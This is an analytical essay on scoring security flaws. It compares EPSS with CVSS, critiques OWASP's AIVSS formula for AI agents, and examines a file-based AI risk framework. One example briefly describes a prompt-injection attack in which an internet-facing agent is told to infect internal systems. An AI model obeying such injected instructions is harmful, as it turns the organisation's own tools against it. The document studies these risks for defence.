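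*Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company behind the model, describes three measures for methods of choosing which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the method selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. Effort is the share of all flaws that the method selects. A method can reach full coverage by selecting every flaw, so coverage means little without the other two measures.

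Tenable's *EPSS zeigt starke Leistung bei der Vorhersage von Exploits* gives figures for an earlier version of the model. Repairing every flaw with a forecast of at least 60% achieved about 60% coverage and 80% efficiency. Lowering the threshold to 10% raised coverage to 80% and cut efficiency to 50%.

Version 5 followed in June 2026. In a test on data from 4 May, it scored 0.633 for how well it ranked exploited flaws above the others, as Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. (A score of 0.633 doesn't mean that 63% of the forecasts were right.)

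Over half of the 318,000 published flaws, or at least 159,000, have a CVSS score of 7 or more. Empirical Security sees evidence that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws in a month. Even if all of those flaws scored 7 or more, a rule to repair every flaw with such a score would select a group in which attackers exploit fewer than 8% that month.

EPSS predicts attacks far better than severity scores do, but it covers only one part of risk. FIRST says that EPSS measures threat and that users need other methods to assess the rest. EPSS forecasts attempted attacks anywhere in the world, so it doesn't show whether an attack would reach a particular bank, succeed there or do much damage.

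### When severity and forecasts disagree

The SANS Internet Storm Center contrasts an unexploited flaw in obscure software, rated 9.8, with a flaw rated 6.5 that criminals are using for ransomware. Suppose the bank has four flaws like these and time to repair two.

| Location of the flaw | CVSS score | Forecast for 30 days | Loss if exploited at the bank | Forecast × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment server | 9.8 | 0.1% | €50 million | €50,000 |
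| Old reporting tool | 8.8 | 0.2% | €100,000 | €200 |
| Staff web portal | 6.5 | 60% | €50,000 | €30,000 |
| Document converter | 5.4 | 15% | €20,000 | €3,000 |

A severity threshold of 7 selects the flaws in the payment server and the reporting tool. A forecast threshold of 10% selects those in the web portal and the document converter. Selecting by the forecast multiplied by the loss gives the payment server and the web portal, one from each pair.

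The last column isn't the bank's expected loss, because a flaw that attackers exploit somewhere may never cause trouble at this bank. If attacks on all four flaws are about equally likely to reach the bank, the column still ranks the flaws correctly. The product formula works reasonably well here because one factor comes from observed attacks and the other from the bank's own accounts.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

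AI has no equivalent of EPSS for attacks on models, so its scores rely more on judgement. OWASP, the software security non-profit, is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The method starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

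uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include the agent's independence, the power of its tools, how long its memory lasts, and whether it can change its own instructions or code. Each factor gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if only demonstration code exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

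In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker types instructions into an internet-facing agent that can write and run code, and the agent infects the company's internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and the factors add up to 9. With demonstration code and weak defences, the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52, which raises the final score to 9.9.

All ten factors describe the system. The attacker's behaviour affects only the threat multiplier, whose effect depends heavily on the CVSS score. The table shows this for the same agent with weak defences.

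| CVSS score of the flaw | Final score with no known exploit | Final score when attackers are exploiting it |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 2.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 |

News of real attacks barely changes the severe flaw's score, which is already close to 10, but it raises the minor flaw from medium to critical. OWASP also treats demonstration code as almost equal to active exploitation, reasoning that attackers can use AI to quickly turn such code into real attacks. That may be true of agents now, but demonstration code was a poor predictor of attacks in Allodi and Massacci's data.

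The mitigation factor is even harder to justify. A flaw with the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7 if the assessor calls the defences strong, so no flaw with strong defences can be rated high or critical. Yet no defence can reduce a score by more than a third, however well it works. OWASP says its designers chose this limit by consensus and will adjust it when organisations report how well their defences perform. It also warns users not to average the scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

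### Scores from project files

Another framework tries to leave less to the assessor. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) calculate how feasible each attack is from files in a software project:

1. An assessor checks named files for evidence of each security control and rates it from 0 to 3 by a written guide. For limits on queries, for example, 0 means no limit and 3 means a limit that adapts to use. If the files contain no evidence, the control gets 0.
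2. Fixed rules combine the controls into a strength for each defence listed in ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI. The weakest essential control sets the limit, but where controls can replace one another, the strongest one counts.
3. Each attack technique gets a feasibility from 0 to 3. It is 3 if any core defence is missing, and 0 only if every core defence has full strength and the optional ones are nearly as strong.

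The framework also has an impact rating from 0 to 3, which the system's owner is supposed to provide. Public project files don't show how people use the software, so in their tests Huang and colleagues gave every attack on every project an impact of 2 and took only the feasibility ratings from the files.

They used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to prove 302 statements about the rules. Some of these proofs show that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. A similar check would have caught the misprinted formula in FRAME, where more serious harm lowers the score. The proofs show that the calculation behaves as intended, but they can't show that the rules match what attackers can do.

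Huang and colleagues then rated five open-source projects on 54 attack techniques, using the 15 of 62 controls that they could assess from public files. They also calculated what would happen if each project raised a common set of up to eight controls to the top level.

| Project | Purpose | Techniques at highest feasibility | After raising the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| KServe | Running models on clusters of servers | 19 | 19 |
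| vLLM | Running language models | 25 | 25 |
| TorchServe | Running models built with PyTorch | 30 | 25 |
| Ultralytics | Recognising objects in images | 42 | 38 |
| Cassava example | Demonstrating a classifier of cassava leaves | 54 | 43 |

Two assessors independently rated the 15 controls for KServe and vLLM. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and differed by more than one level only once. But in nine of the 18 matching cases, neither assessor found any evidence. They agreed in only nine of the 21 cases where at least one of them found some.

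Huang and colleagues argue that differences of one level are unlikely to change the results much. However, seven of the 12 disagreements were about whether a control existed at all, and the rules give an attack the highest feasibility level whenever a core defence is missing. The study doesn't report whether the second assessor's ratings would have led to different feasibility levels.

To test whether the score responds to changes, the researchers copied KServe and vLLM and added two real controls, an automatically generated list of software components and an automatic scan for faulty code. In each project, the feasibility score of one of the 54 techniques fell from 1 to 0, and the rest stayed the same. The small change is sensible, since neither control would stop someone from flooding a model with queries. But the test shows only that the score responds to changes in a project's files.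 A project could get a better score by adding a document that describes an emergency plan nobody has practised, while a company's excellent private controls would not improve its score.

The researchers say their framework doesn't forecast attacks. The cassava demonstration project has the worst possible rating, but attackers have much more reason to study vLLM, which organisations use to run their language models. A buyer who read the ratings as forecasts would worry about the wrong project.

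Fixed rules make a score reproducible, but someone still has to choose the rules. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as essential, all five projects got the highest feasibility for all 54 techniques, both before and after the improvements. Two teams could therefore start with the same files, apply different rules correctly and reach very different conclusions. Only records of attacks could show which set of rules was more accurate. The high marks that specialists gave FRAME don't answer this question, because the specialists were judging whether its rankings seemed plausible.

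### Why AI lacks the records

A fair test of whether risk scores predict attacks needs many attacks. Suppose attackers hit 1% of low-scoring AI systems in a year and 2% of high-scoring ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence, a researcher would have to follow about 2,300 systems in each group for a year and would expect about 70 confirmed attacks in total. Foundjem and colleagues found only 12 in seven years of incomplete incident records.

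Researchers also need to know how many systems attackers could have hit. Fifty attacks in a year would be a rate of 1% among 5,000 exposed systems but 0.01% among 500,000. For software, the national database lists published flaws, including those that nobody has attacked. AI systems have no such list, and the totals from internet scans depend heavily on what researchers count as exposed. A case-control study would also need risk scores for the systems that attackers left alone, and the scans don't provide them.

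Software researchers can also combine records from thousands of organisations that run the same program, because a CVE number identifies the same flaw everywhere. The bank's fraud detector exists in only one place, and a payment that fools it may not fool another bank's model. This problem is smaller for the shared software around AI models. When a flaw in a program such as vLLM gets a CVE number, EPSS produces a forecast for it, but that forecast doesn't cover evasion or prompt injection against the model itself.

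Models also change too fast for records to build up. The bank retrains its detector every week, so a year of fraud data covers 52 versions, and a score based on tests in January may not apply to the model in use by June. If the investigators' assistant runs on an outside company's language model, the supplier can replace it without the bank changing anything. Software changes too, but a flaw in a given version stays the same until someone repairs it, so researchers have time to see whether attackers use it.

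The bank could still test its own scores on fraud, where customers' complaints eventually reveal most successful attacks. It would record its forecasts and compare them with later losses. But acting on the scores would distort the comparison. Suppose the bank correctly predicts ten successful campaigns a year at the online checkout and four at shop terminals, and then strengthens the checkout. If two campaigns then succeed at the checkout and four at the terminals, the original ranking will look wrong because the bank acted on it.

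Counting attempts as well as successes would help, although attackers may also move away from a target that has become harder to attack. If the bank has several weaknesses with similar scores and can't repair them all at once, it can run a better test. It can choose at random which to repair first, then compare the losses from the unrepaired ones with the losses predicted from their scores.
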